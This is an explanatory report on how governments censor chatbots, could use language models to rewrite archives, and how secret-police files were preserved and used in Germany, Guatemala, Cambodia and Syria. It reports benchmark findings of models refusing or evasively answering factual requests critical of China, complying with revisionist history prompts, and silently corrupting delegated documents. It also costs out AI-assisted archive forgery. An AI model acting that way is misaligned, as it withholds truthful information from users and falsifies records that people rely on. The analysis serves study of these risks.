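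The requests were otherwise identical, so general caution about politics cannot explain the gap. The experiment does not show whether Chinese regulation caused it. American models also refused 23 per cent of requests about China but almost none about other places.

When the researchers repeated the test in Chinese, the models changed the subject or gave heavily qualified answers in 23 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent in English. Users may find an evasive answer harder to recognize as censorship than a refusal, because it can look like a complete answer. The study included no questions about history, though, and developers may treat a question about 1989 differently from a request for help with a petition.

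In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked models to write social media posts supporting 50 factual claims critical of China, including that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. For comparison, they used 50 uncontroversial political facts, such as that Paris hosted the 2024 Olympics. The table shows, for some of the models, the percentage of requests that produced a post with the claim intact.

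| Model | Uncontroversial claims | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (China) | 96 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | 96 | 41 |
| Kimi K3 (China) | 88 | 24 |
| GLM 5.2 (China) | 99 | 92 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (US) | 95 | 77 |
| Gemma 4 31B (US) | 97 | 97 |
| Claude Opus 5 (US) | 70 | 83 |

GLM 5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, showed almost no sign of political filtering, so Chinese developers do not all restrict the same material, at least in English, the only language tested. Part of Kimi K3's restriction came from a filter in the running service, which blocked 55 of the 200 requests critical of China before the model could answer. DeepSeek appears to have built some of its restrictions into the model itself. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) cites research on an earlier DeepSeek model whose built-in restrictions persisted across languages and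 passed to other models trained on its output.

Ko's own test of 17 models on Taiwan's status is much weaker evidence. DeepSeek Chat gave acceptable answers to five of ten questions in Chinese but only one in English, and Ko suspects deliberate propaganda aimed at foreigners. But Ko is a Taiwanese legislator who scored most of the answers alone and failed any that did not acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty. Ko cites two other Chinese models for the same pattern, but each model's scores in the two languages differed by only one question.

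### Whether chatbots can reveal suppressed history

A chatbot can also give people history that their government suppresses. It can summarize foreign sources for someone who reads only Chinese or Russian, and answer a vague question from someone who does not know the forbidden name or date to search for. People can download an open model and run it where no company can filter or record their questions. Even YandexGPT, using Ruwiki's censored articles, gave Meduza instructions for getting around Russia's website blocks, with a warning that this might be illegal.

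The results for GLM 5.2 support this argument less strongly than they seem to. The researchers put each claim in the request, so the user already had to know that soldiers had suppressed the protests. A model may repeat a fact given in the request but omit it when someone asks an open question, such as what happened in Beijing in 1989. Waight and colleagues' results suggest that an answer in Chinese is also likely to be more favorable to the government than one in English. The people who would learn the most from a foreign chatbot may also be unable to use one.

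Chatbots probably help most when a user already doubts the official version and can ask several models, or the same model in two languages. Someone with no such doubts is more likely to use whatever chatbot comes with their phone or search engine. Even a correct answer is not a record with its own provenance, so a reader who wants proof still needs the document, and a government that controls the archive can deny that the document exists.

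### How many people rely on them

A survey from before ChatGPT's release, cited by Trokhymovych and colleagues, ranked Wikipedia sixth among sources of information about history, ahead of museum visits, college courses and social media. Ruwiki says it has more than two million entries, but that figure doesn't show how many people read it. Russia had not blocked Wikipedia when The Economist wrote about Ruwiki, after Navalny's death in February 2024, so readers could still choose between the two.

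Waight and colleagues found 822 usable questions mentioning Xi or the Communist Party in the Chinese part of a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. People evidently ask chatbots about politics, but the collection is not a representative sample of users. OpenAI's own analysis of ChatGPT messages in 2025 classed about a quarter as seeking information but had no separate category for history. Chatbot companies could count such questions in their logs. Surveys would be less reliable in China or Russia, where people have good reason not to tell a stranger that they asked about Tiananmen or Katyn.

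## Rewriting archives with AI

A government can shape a chatbot's answers without changing the underlying documents, but it could also use language models to rewrite the documents themselves. There appears to be no publicly documented case of a government using AI to rewrite a whole state archive. Ruwiki is perhaps the closest known project, but it is an encyclopedia, and its editors changed fewer than 2 per cent of the articles in its first months. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that closed archives haven't been rewritten, because proving that a file was rewritten usually requires an older copy.

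### What limited forgery by hand

The first limit on rewriting archives was labour. Soviet security officers spent about three months preparing false evidence about a single crime, the Katyn massacre. A state archive covers hundreds of thousands of events, and someone had to read every page to find the few that needed changing.

Large forgeries also involve many people, any of whom may talk. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of revealing the operation, it has about a 90 per cent chance of staying secret with ten people, but less than 1 per cent with 500.

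Some forgeries have visible flaws. A photograph may be badly airbrushed, or a letter may have been typed on a machine built after the letter's date. A forged document may also contradict genuine ones about the same event.

AI removes most of the labour of rewriting archives and reduces the number of people who have to know about it. It does little to fix flaws in paper originals. It helps a forger avoid contradictions, but only between documents that the government controls.

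### What a rewrite would cost

Language models process text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and companies charge by the token. Suppose an archive has 100 million pages, somewhat more than the police archive found in Guatemala, with 500 tokens (about 375 English words) on each. A model that read and rewrote every page once would read 50 billion tokens and write as many. For its Mistral Large 4 model, the French company Mistral (2026) charges $0.70 per million tokens read and $2.10 per million written:

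50,000 × $0.70 + 50,000 × $2.10 = $35,000 + $105,000 = $140,000

A typist who took ten minutes a page would need more than 8,000 years of full-time work.

A forger who rewrote only one page in a hundred would pay even less, because reading the whole archive would still cost $35,000 but the rewriting would add only about $1,000. The other 99 per cent of the archive would be genuine, so a researcher who checked a few pages at random would probably find nothing wrong.

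The calculation leaves out several larger costs:

- **Scanning.** Workers have to unpack the files, remove staples and photograph each sheet. At an assumed ten cents a page, that comes to $10 million.
- **Text recognition.** Software has to turn the images into text. Mistral's *Pricing* page lists this at $4 per 1,000 pages, or $400,000 for the archive.
- **Related documents.** To keep a page consistent with the rest of the archive, the model has to read other pages too. Reading 20 related pages for each one would raise the reading cost from $35,000 to $735,000 at the standard price.
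- **Checking.** A person who spent one minute on each page would need about 830 years. Checking a 1 per cent sample would take eight.
- **Replacing the originals.** Someone has to produce new paper files with convincing ink, stamps and signatures, and put them back in the right boxes.

Most governments could afford this, except perhaps the cost of replacing the originals. If the records exist only in a database, scanning, text recognition and replacement cost nothing, so digital registries and court systems are much easier targets than old paper files.

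### Fewer people who can refuse

Officials can disobey or leak orders, as some did in South Africa. A government that used AI to rewrite a digital archive might need only a few administrators and an official to decide what to change. Mistral Large 4 is an open model, so the government could run it on its own computers, beyond Mistral's control.

A model might still refuse to cooperate. The most direct evidence on requests for false history comes from Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* They compiled HistoricalMisinfo, a set of 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. For each event they wrote a factual account and a revisionist one that a government or political movement has promoted. They asked five models to write about the events in 11 scenarios, such as a textbook passage, a newspaper article and a museum label. Three other models judged by majority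 vote whether each answer was closer to the factual account.

Under neutral prompts, between 10.6 per cent (Grok-3-mini) and 31.6 per cent (Mistral-7B) of answers were no closer to the factual account than to the revisionist one. When the prompt asked for the revisionist version, the share rose to between 80.7 per cent (GPT-4.1-mini) and 96.9 per cent (Mistral-7B).

Under neutral prompts, the models rarely endorsed the false version outright. More often they left out or softened the worst facts, or presented both versions as equally valid. A softened answer might call a state-caused famine "agricultural difficulties". Museum labels, social media posts and commemorative speeches were among the least factual formats, while fact checks and structured data records were among the most factual. One model, asked for a museum label about a 1957 Soviet industrial accident, described a burst dam. The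 real accident was the explosion of a nuclear waste tank at Kyshtym.

The results have several limits. All five models were medium-sized, and developers have since released more capable ones. No professional historians helped choose the events or write the accounts, and seven countries supply 84 per cent of the entries. The judges were also AI models, and their majority verdict matched that of human raters 86 per cent of the time in a sample of only 30 answers. The judges could also mark down an answer for presenting both sides when the prompt had asked for debate arguments.

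Models also differ more than these figures suggest. *SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le et al., 2025) tested eight models on 64 requests for historical revisionism, including one for a realistic fake photograph of a political enemy's ancestors collaborating with an oppressor. By one of its two measures, Claude Sonnet 4 complied with one request and Mistral-7B with 40. A government can choose the most compliant model, so refusals by the others don't protect anyone from it.

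Ortu and colleagues used 11 scenarios, one of which involved modifying a data record. All their requests concerned contested historical events, which gives a model some reason for caution. But changing "4 May" to "7 May" in a prison log looks like an ordinary correction, so even a cautious model might not detect the falsification.

### Errors in the rewritten text

Models also make changes that nobody asked for. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, including accounting and genealogy. Each model had to make a substantial edit, such as splitting a ledger by type of expense, and then reverse it. A perfect model would have returned the original document. After 20 such steps, the three best models had corrupted an average of 25 per cent of the content.

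About 80 per cent of the damage the models caused came from occasional failures in which a document lost a tenth or more of its score at once. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest tended to keep it but make it wrong, which is harder to notice.

Rewriting each page once is easier than this test. After one edit and its reversal, the three best models preserved 94 to 97 per cent of the content, and over many steps models generally preserved short documents better than long ones. Newer models will probably do better, since the score of OpenAI's models after 20 steps rose from 14.7 to 71.5 per cent in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. But a model that damaged only one page in a thousand would still damage 100,000 pages of the archive. Many of those errors would affect facts the government did not want to change, such as the date on which someone's pension begins. Investigators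 could find these errors, and officials would have less reliable records for their own work.

A forger could reduce the damage by using the model only to find the relevant passages, then using an ordinary program to replace a few words. Laban and colleagues found that four models did slightly worse when given tools for editing files and running code, but the tasks were much harder than replacing a date.

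AI models edit images less reliably than text, which makes paper files harder to falsify because they contain handwriting, stamps and signatures. In a small test of nine image models, none scored above 65 per cent for closeness to the original after two edits. The score doesn't measure whether a viewer would notice anything wrong, but anyone with a copy of the original could see the differences.

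Laboratories can also test the paper and ink of a supposed original, and AI doesn't help a forger pass those tests. A government could avoid these tests by scanning an archive and then destroying the paper. Offices sometimes do this to save space, so outsiders would have difficulty recognizing it as preparation for forgery.

### The consistency problem

Suppose police arrested a student on 4 May, a bomb exploded on 6 May, and a court later convicted him of planting it. To hide the injustice, officials decide to change the date of his arrest to 7 May. They cannot change only the arrest report, because other records depend on the same date.

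| Record | What has to change | Who may have a copy or know the original date |
|---|---|---|
| Court file | The date of his first hearing, 5 May | His lawyer |
| Prison log | His entry, and the numbering of every entry after it | Prisoners whose own papers quote those numbers |
| Police payroll | Overtime for the night of 4 May | The bank and the officers |
| Newspaper | A report of the arrest, printed on 5 May | Subscribers and foreign libraries |

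Each correction can require others. Moving entries in the prison log leaves other prisoners' files with the wrong numbers. If the overtime is moved to another night, it no longer matches the duty roster, and an officer may appear to have worked in two places at once.

Small error rates therefore matter. Suppose a forger has to change five documents for each arrest and gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all five right is 0.99⁵, or about 95 per cent. If the forger altered the records of 10,000 arrests, the records of roughly 490 would contain a contradiction, and an investigator would need to find only a few to doubt the whole archive.

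AI weakens this protection inside the archive. A clerk looking for every mention of the student would have to know which offices might have recorded him, but a model can search every office's records, including documents that give only his nickname or cell number. The transport records that helped prove Soviet guilt for Katyn had survived in other offices. A government with a searchable archive could find and alter such records before any historian saw them.

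A government that uses AI to change the date of an arrest in its own archives cannot alter the newspaper in a foreign library or the notes of a lawyer who has left the country. Closing outside sources therefore makes rewriting easier. If the government bans private newspapers, confiscates lawyers' files and punishes families who keep letters, most of the remaining documents about the arrest will be its own. Closing those sources before the arrest is even more effective, because nobody outside the state will have recorded the date. A government that has not done so can still call the newspaper report a fabrication, but anyone with proof of what the prison log contained before the change can contradict it.

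Once a government controls all the records, agreement between them proves little. If one office has altered five documents, a reader who finds the same date in all five has only one source. Scottish criminal law requires a second, independent source for crucial facts, as *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) explains. Applying this rule to a state archive would mean looking for at least one document that the state could not have changed.

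### Genuine evidence dismissed as fake

Once people know that AI can fabricate documents and recordings, an official can dismiss genuine ones as fabrications. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend".

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments, with more than 15,000 American adults, on whether politicians gain support by dismissing true stories as misinformation. Participants learned of real scandals involving politicians, then read a made-up response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. Some responses stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, while others accused political opponents. Both types raised support for the politician among participants who had read about the scandal, and by more than apologizing or staying silent did. The claims mostly failed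 when participants had seen a video of the scandal. A fact-check could also cancel the benefit.

Participants who backed the politician did not consistently stop believing the story. Some apparently just wanted a reason to keep supporting him. The experiments concern American politicians and voters, so they do not show how a judge or someone living under a dictatorship would respond.

Video may also protect the truth less well than it did in those experiments, because AI-generated video has improved. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), viewers mistook 36 per cent of authentic clips for AI-generated ones. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people correctly identified about 80 per cent of real photographs, 58 per cent of AI-generated pictures of everyday scenes and only 40 per cent of AI-generated pictures of less ordinary scenes. Participants in such tests know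 that some of the material is fake, which probably makes them more suspicious than usual.

This kind of suspicion is especially harmful in an archive that is mostly genuine. If an archive holds 950 real photographs and 50 AI-generated ones, viewers who correctly identify 80 per cent of the real photographs and 58 per cent of the fakes will reject 190 real photographs and 29 fakes. About 87 per cent of the photographs they reject will be genuine.

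Many people do not look for technical signs of forgery. In March 2024 the news presenter Jonny Gould posted a recording in which General al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army, seemed to discuss an attack on civilians. Investigators found that AI had generated it. According to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), most commenters distrusted the recording, but only 10.3 per cent of the comments mentioned AI. Commenters judged it mainly by who had posted it and whether it fitted their politics, and they would presumably reject a genuine recording on the same grounds.

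In court, a false claim of forgery can help a defendant even if the judges reject it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) discusses trials at the International Criminal Court, which prosecutes individuals for war crimes and other atrocities. A commander shown on video giving an unlawful order might claim that someone cloned his voice. Prosecutors might then have to find experts, trace the file and call the person who recorded it, if that person is still alive and willing to testify.

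A ruler could benefit from a partly rewritten archive in the same way. Once investigators prove that some files are false, former officials can claim that the genuine files against them are false too. They could even make that claim about an unaltered archive if the government had the tools to alter it.

### AI tools for archivists

Archivists can use the same software at the same prices. Text recognition makes scanned pages searchable by name, place or file number. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. A researcher can then search for beatings in custody and find reports that describe them only by a police euphemism. Mistral charges $0.10 per million tokens for its embedding model, so indexing all 100 million pages would cost about $5,000, not counting text recognition.

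Such an index would be most useful for collections too large to read. Catalogues of secret-police files often list people by name only, and a model could suggest links between a person's file, an informer's reports and a prison register. It could also translate documents and flag arrests dated differently in two records. Those discrepancies may reveal a forgery, though many will be clerical mistakes.

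An archivist comparing two copies of a text should start with an ordinary comparison program, which lists every difference without adding false ones. A language model can then help sort the differences, for example by separating corrected spellings from changes to names and dates. With scans, the archivist first has to rule out errors in text recognition. The method requires an older copy, so it helps most where someone has saved one outside the government's reach.

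Archivists who use AI may also introduce errors that go unnoticed. A model that misreads one name may add an innocent person to a list of informers, and a fluent summary may leave out the most serious abuse in a file. Archivists can limit the harm by never letting a model overwrite a record. If they store its transcripts and summaries separately and link each one to the original scan, readers can check any passage against the source.

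A searchable archive also makes it easier to find people whom the files could endanger, such as witnesses or victims of sexual violence. Archivists may therefore have to restrict access to the index even when they let researchers read individual files.

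## What surviving secret-police files made possible

Prosecutors, employers and families can use secret-police files only after someone has secured and organized them and the law allows access.

### Securing and cataloguing the files

In March 2011 Egyptian protesters stormed a former secret-police headquarters because they feared that agents were shredding and burning the files. Within days they were posting documents on Twitter and Facebook. *Archiving Memory after Mass Atrocities* (Ciorciari 2012) recommends a slower approach, in which an impartial body collects and orders the documents before applying clear rules on what it may publish and how people can challenge it. Victims understandably dislike the delay. But if a protester takes a page home, nobody can easily show which file it came from, and a court may doubt that it is authentic.

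Ciorciari also argues that national archives are not always the best custodian, especially during a transition. He is not neutral, since he advises the Documentation Center of Cambodia, a private organization that holds such records, but Guatemala's experience supports him.

In 2005 investigators from Guatemala's human rights ombudsman, working on an unrelated case, found the National Police archive in a half-finished warehouse full of rats, bats and mould. The historian Kirsten Weld describes the rescue in a chapter of *Archives and Human Rights*, edited by Boel, Canavaggio and González Quintana (2021). The country had fewer than ten trained archivists, so human rights organizations lent staff, university students joined, and foreign experts taught them to clean and organize the papers. At its height the project had about 150 workers and more than two million dollars a year. It opened a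 public reading service by 2009 and eventually scanned some 20 million of the roughly 75 million pages, storing copies in the United States and Switzerland.

### Germany's records law

East Germans who had occupied the Stasi's offices to stop the shredding also wanted to read the files. The archive opened on 3 October 1990, the day of German unification, and the Stasi Records Act took effect on 29 December 1991. The law gives different readers different parts of the same file:

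- People whom the Stasi watched can see what it recorded about them.
- Researchers and journalists can see the names of officers and informers, but the archive blacks out information about the people they watched unless those people consent.
- Public employers can ask whether someone worked for the Stasi, and they decide what to do with the answer.
- Public agencies can use the files in criminal investigations, pension cases and claims for rehabilitation or compensation.

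Dagmar Hovestädt, spokeswoman for the Stasi archive, reports in Boel and colleagues' book that it had received 7.3 million requests by early 2020. More than three million came from individuals, and about a million of those were repeat requests. She concedes that prosecutions of Stasi and party members were "not immensely successful" and that compensation came slowly. The files were much more useful for screening and for people who wanted to know what had happened to them.

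Germany could open its files quickly because the East German state had ceased to exist. Its former leaders had no power to block the law, and no successor intelligence service needed the files. Some other Eastern European countries began opening theirs up to 15 years later.

### Paraguay's "Archive of Terror"

After the Paraguayan dictator Alfredo Stroessner fell, Martín Almada, a former political prisoner, went looking for his own police file. In December 1992 he and a judge found hundreds of thousands of pages at a police station outside the capital, Asunción. Journalists called the collection the "Archive of Terror".

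Paraguay's secret-police archive included correspondence with the security services of neighbouring dictatorships, which in the 1970s exchanged intelligence and helped one another kidnap and kill exiles under an arrangement called Operation Condor. Paraguay's copies of these letters could replace papers that other governments had destroyed or hidden. Argentine prosecutors used documents from the archive in an Operation Condor trial that ended in 2016 with the conviction of several former officers. Paraguay's former dictator, Alfredo Stroessner, had fled to Brazil in 1989 and died there in 2006 without facing trial.

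### Convictions and searches in Guatemala

The most important conviction to draw on Guatemala's police archive concerned crimes soldiers committed in 1981. They abducted, tortured and raped Emma Guadalupe Molina Theissen, and her 14-year-old brother, Marco Antonio, disappeared. In May 2018 a court convicted four retired senior officers, including Manuel Benedicto Lucas García, a former chief of the army's general staff, and acquitted a fifth. It sentenced the four to a combined total of more than 200 years in prison. According to Weld, the archive supplied indispensable documents. The police had often acted on orders from military intelligence, so their files could incriminate army officers too.

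The archivists also worked with forensic anthropologists, who exhume mass graves and identify remains by DNA. Together they tried to match unidentified bodies in Guatemala City's main cemetery with police records. A DNA test can confirm an identity only if a relative has given a sample, and a police report of where a body was found may help investigators work out which family to ask.

### How a court authenticated the S-21 files

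The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, ran a prison in Phnom Penh called S-21, where only a handful of inmates survived. Its director, Kaing Guek Eav, known as Duch, fled the Vietnamese army without destroying the files. Local people used some of the papers as fuel or to wrap food at a nearby market, but a museum and the Documentation Center saved many of the rest. A court set up by Cambodia and the United Nations convicted Duch in 2010 and increased his sentence to life in prison two years later.

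Vincent de Wilde d'Estmael, who worked for the court's prosecutors, explains in Boel and colleagues' book how the judges tested such documents. They questioned the Documentation Center's leaders at length about how they had collected and stored the papers, then presumed the Center's documents authentic unless there was reason to doubt them. The judges could also compare letterheads, signatures and handwriting. Duch and former guards, interrogators and photographers recognized papers from S-21. Printed speeches by Khmer Rouge leaders matched transcripts that the CIA and the BBC had independently made of radio broadcasts at the time. In two rulings in the first trial of surviving senior leaders, the judges rejected only 17 of about 5,000 documents.

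S-21's interrogators had tortured prisoners into confessing to invented plots, so the confessions were unreliable even when the documents were authentic. The court allowed them only as evidence against people accused of the torture, and only to prove that the prisoners had made them. But it accepted as evidence the prisoners' names, their dates of arrest and execution, and officials' notes in the margins. Some notes showed who had received a confession, which helped link the prison to Nuon Chea, the regime's second-in-command. In November 2018 the court sentenced him and the former head of state, Khieu Samphan, to life imprisonment, as it had in an earlier trial.

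The court's caution also affected its count of the dead. Investigating judges had identified at least 15,101 prisoners at S-21, and prosecutors later raised the figure to 18,133 by adding execution lists and named photographs. The trial judges relied on only some types of document and found that at least 11,742 people had been executed. A criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a historian can use the higher figure with a caveat.

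Of the 2,148 documents from security centres in the 2018 case, 94 per cent came from S-21, Duch's prison, and the rest from one other site, although the Khmer Rouge had around 200 such centres. The surviving files therefore contain far more about S-21 than about places where the staff burned their papers or kept fewer.

### Invented informers and police categories

Secret-police officers could look more productive by exaggerating how many informers they had recruited. They might register someone who had refused to cooperate, or who did not know that a talkative acquaintance was an officer. The Stasi had about 180,000 registered informers in 1989. If only one in a hundred of those registrations had been false, 1,800 people would have been wrongly listed.

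A name in a card index is therefore weak evidence. Historians look for several kinds of document and consider how each could mislead them.

| Document | What it suggests | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Registration card | An officer opened a file on the person | The person may have refused or never known |
| Signed pledge | The person agreed to inform | The person may have signed under threat and reported nothing |
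| Receipt for money | The police paid the person | The officer may have forged it and kept the money |
| Handwritten report | The person gave information | The information may have been harmless |
| Same information in the victim's file | The police used the report | A hidden microphone may have supplied it |

Historians can check a surviving secret-police file against sources outside the police. If an officer recorded a meeting in Leipzig on a day when the supposed informer was in hospital in Rostock, the meeting probably didn't happen. An officer could invent a name more easily than years of reports that agreed with other people's files and with events. This is the reasoning behind Joinet's rule on corroborating intelligence files.

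The police also chose the categories they used to describe people. Czechoslovakia's secret police, the StB, kept lists of "former people", many of whom were landowners, small business owners or better-off peasants, according to the *Informers Up Close Online Appendix* (2024). A secret 1959 order classed them as enemies. A researcher who counted them as opponents of the regime would mistake police suspicion for acts of opposition. The police files are still good evidence of whom the police feared and how they treated those people. To learn what those people thought, researchers need letters, interviews and the records of families or independent organizations.

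### Harm to innocent people and political misuse

Reading a secret-police file can hurt the person it describes. The Romanian novelist Tanase learned that the friend he trusted most had informed on him. "In a way, I haven't even recovered today," he told The Washington Times (2009). Some people prefer not to read theirs. History News Network summarizes a survey of 134 people who had chosen not to read their Stasi files. More than three-quarters said the information was no longer relevant, over half did not want to know whether colleagues, friends or relatives had informed on them, and about 30 per cent doubted that the files would be true.

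This is a good argument for letting each person decide whether to read their file, as Germany does, and for hiding information about third parties, but a weaker one for closing the archive, because former officers may know its secrets or have copies at home. In February 2016 the widow of Czesław Kiszczak, who had run communist Poland's secret police, produced a file indicating that Lech Wałęsa had been an informer from 1970 to 1976, before he led the opposition and became president. Wałęsa denies it. Nobody has shown that Kiszczak used the file to blackmail Wałęsa, but for decades Kiszczak could have released it whenever he chose.

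Politicians also fight over who controls the files and what they mean. Gokariksel (2019) describes lustration in Poland as a struggle mainly between conservative nationalists and secular liberals, who include former Communists and dissidents. A government that controls an archive can leak its rivals' files and keep its allies' files secret. Equal access for all parties, an independent custodian and a right to answer an accusation in court reduce this risk, but a determined government can weaken all three.

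### What research says about lustration

The danger of blackmail is also an argument for opening the files. In *Can Transitional Justice Improve the Quality of Representation in New Democracies?*, Ang and Nalepa set out this argument in a mathematical model. A politician who once informed for the secret police faces a demand from his former officer, who may or may not still have proof. He can offer a policy concession of size *x*, which lowers his payoff by *x*² because it moves policy away from what he and his voters want. If he refuses and the officer has proof, exposure lowers his payoff by *F*.

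Suppose the politician believes that the officer has proof with probability *π* and would stay silent in return for a concession. Refusing then carries an expected loss of *πF*, so the politician will make a concession of size *x* only if the loss from it, *x*², is no more than *πF*. The largest concession he will make is √(*πF*).

If *F* is 1 and *π* is 0.64, he will concede up to 0.8. If lustration makes most of the evidence public and reduces *π* to 0.16, he will concede no more than 0.4. As Ang and Nalepa point out, the formula also implies that former officers have more power over politicians whose secrets are still hidden when voters punish former informers more harshly.

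Ang and Nalepa test the theory with data on 84 countries that became democracies after 1946 and conclude that severe enough lustration can improve representation. They have to judge this by how well parties represent voters through their programmes, because successful blackmail leaves no public record. They acknowledge that most earlier research on policies towards former officials and collaborators found ambiguous effects.

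*The Impact of Lustration on Democratization in Post-Communist Countries* (2014) compares the type and scope of lustration policies in 12 countries and finds a robust relationship with democracy. Cause and effect are hard to separate with so few countries, because those with strong democratic movements are also more likely to pass strict lustration laws. Ang and Nalepa cite research by Horne suggesting that exposing a large network of informers can make citizens trust one another less, while broad compulsory screening can increase their trust in government.

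Removing officials has a clearer drawback than exposing them. In *After Authoritarianism*, Nalepa argues that governments should use transparency widely but purge known members of the old regime sparingly, according to a review by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). A purge can make the civil service more loyal to the new democracy, but it removes people who know how to do the work.

The effect of letting citizens read their files is harder to measure, because all former East Germans gained access at the same time. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2020) estimates the effect of Stasi spying by comparing areas with different densities of informers, including areas on either side of administrative borders. It finds persistently lower trust in other people and in institutions where spying was denser. The researchers took their informer numbers from the surviving Stasi files,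 as ZEW's *Stasi Spying Victims Have Social and Economic Disadvantages* explains, so the archive made the study possible. But the study measures the harm from surveillance, not the effect of opening the files. Some of the distrust could have come from reading them, since people in heavily watched places had more betrayals to discover.

### Brazil's files without trials

Brazil has extensive records of its military dictatorship but has held few trials. After the dictatorship ended in 1985, an amnesty law from the period continued to protect the people responsible for torture and killings. A National Truth Commission began work in May 2012. It could demand documents and question people, but it could not punish anyone. The National Archives gave it access to millions of documents, and it collected 1,116 testimonies. The archivist Aluf Alba Vilar Elias, writing in Boel and colleagues' book, says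 that Brazil was the only country in the Southern Cone not to revise its amnesty law.

Argentina had lost many of its records on the disappeared, but when it reopened criminal cases after 2003, government researchers searched the armed forces' archives for evidence. They found that personnel boards had rewarded officers for "the fight against subversion" and sometimes named the operation. An ordinary promotion file could therefore place an officer at the scene of a crime. Brazilian archivists might find similar papers, but prosecutors could do little with them while the amnesty remained in force.

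### Guatemala's archives under threat again

The convictions in the Molina Theissen case made Guatemala's police archive a target. In August 2018, three months after the verdict, the government of President Jimmy Morales removed the archive's director, Gustavo Meoño, who received death threats and left the country. The remaining staff got temporary contracts and later lost their jobs. In May 2019 the interior minister announced severe restrictions on access and threatened legal action against the foreign institutions that held digital copies. About 55 million pages had not been scanned, so no foreign copy could replace them.

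After the human rights ombudsman's office and other campaigners went to court, the Supreme Court ordered the government on 3 March 2020 to restore the archive's previous staffing and support. Weld was unsure whether President Alejandro Giammattei would comply. The ruling gave campaigners a legal basis for demanding access, but a hostile ministry could still delay appointments and withhold money.

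Guatemala is now trying to save a different collection. Its National Reparations Program, founded in 2003, gathered about 60,000 case files in which victims of the civil war and their relatives described killings, disappearances and sexual violence. President Giammattei ordered the program to close without providing for the files. Workers later found damp boxes and torn, incomplete papers. The presidential human rights commissioner accuses both governments of trying to erase the country's collective memory. The condition of the boxes alone cannot prove this, because neglect would have caused the same damage.

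Campaigners want the files safe before President Bernardo Arévalo leaves office in January 2028 because his successor may not continue the work, the Associated Press reported in 2026. Infobae's *El gobierno impulsa la recuperación del archivo del PNR en Guatemala* (2026) reports that the United Nations is paying for 12 archivists and that the government plans to use the files for a national register of victims. The scanning was still at the planning stage in late August, according to Infobae's *Entre los archivos de la guerra de Guatemala* (2026). If the archivists had been starting from nothing then, each would have had to process about 14 files every working day to finish by January 2028.

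Many of these testimonies could not be collected again because the witnesses are old or dead. Manuel Botom Uz was four when soldiers attacked him and his siblings in 1982, and he disappeared. The little that is known about his case comes from the reparations files. Anthropologists recovered his remains from a clandestine grave 22 years later. Some 45,000 people disappeared during the war, and the government plans to add those still missing to a search database.

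## Smuggling out and preserving evidence of atrocities

Guatemala's archivists now have their government's support, but people who document atrocities while a regime is still committing them have to hide the evidence or get it out of the country, and some die doing so.

The historian Emanuel Ringelblum began a chronicle of Jewish life in German-occupied Warsaw in October 1939. After the Germans sealed the ghetto in November 1940, it grew into a secret archive known as Oneg Shabbat, with several dozen contributors. They saved ration cards, tram tickets, underground newspapers and hundreds of postcards from Jews facing deportation, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Oneg Shabbat Archive*. They also wanted evidence for trials after the war, so they recorded, town by town, what the Germans did, who gave the orders and who helped.

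A teacher and two former students buried the first part of the Ringelblum Archive in ten tin boxes under a school in August 1942, during the mass deportations to the Treblinka death camp. The second part went into two milk cans under the same building in February 1943. The archivists hid the third elsewhere on 18 April, the day before the ghetto uprising began. The Germans murdered Ringelblum and most of his staff. Two survivors led searchers to the boxes in 1946, and the milk cans were found in 1950. Wikipedia's *Ringelblum Archive* puts the recovered material at about 35,000 pages. Nobody has found the third part, despite new searches towards the end of the century, according to Yad Vashem's *Oneg Shabbat Archive*.

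### Moving files out of Syria

In 2011 Bashar al-Assad's government began shooting protesters, and civil war followed. That November Bill Wiley, a Canadian war crimes investigator, started training Syrian lawyers and activists to collect evidence. Many of them had been filming attacks for YouTube. Wiley told them to concentrate on the regime's own documents, because a film of an air strike does not show who ordered it. In 2012 he founded the Commission for International Justice and Accountability (CIJA), a private body that relies on money from governments but has no mandate from any court.

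Rebels who captured an intelligence office usually looted it and set it on fire. CIJA asked them to take the papers out first, seal them in boxes with plastic wrap, and note the place and date, according to the Pulitzer Center's *The Assad Files* (2016). It also asked them to record each time the boxes were moved. They were not to sort through the papers, because a defence lawyer could claim that someone had thrown away documents that helped the accused. At CIJA's headquarters in Western Europe, staff scanned each page, gave it a number and a bar code, and stored the original underground.

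By 2016 CIJA had smuggled about 600,000 pages out of Syria, weighing more than two tonnes. Couriers carried small loads in suitcases. For large loads, scouts drove ahead to look for new checkpoints, and friendly governments negotiated the opening of closed borders. Syrian troops killed one member of the network in an ambush, and three others were wounded. Jihadi fighters caught one courier and threatened to execute him as a regime spy, but released him after CIJA paid a $5,000 fine.

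Photographing the pages would have been safer, but Wiley says photographs can be hard to authenticate in court. In 2016 up to half a million pages were still in Syria because moving them was too dangerous. Investigators had hidden some in caves and buried others. They left several thousand pages with an elderly woman without telling her what the pages were, and she burned them to keep warm.

Other evidence came from inside the government. Abdelmajid Barakat, a young opponent of Assad, got a job summarizing security reports for the Central Crisis Management Cell, the secret committee that ran the crackdown. In early 2012 he searched its members' offices and crossed into Turkey with more than a thousand pages taped to his body. He says that CIJA later questioned him for three days and photographed the papers. He kept the originals and promised to supply them for a trial.

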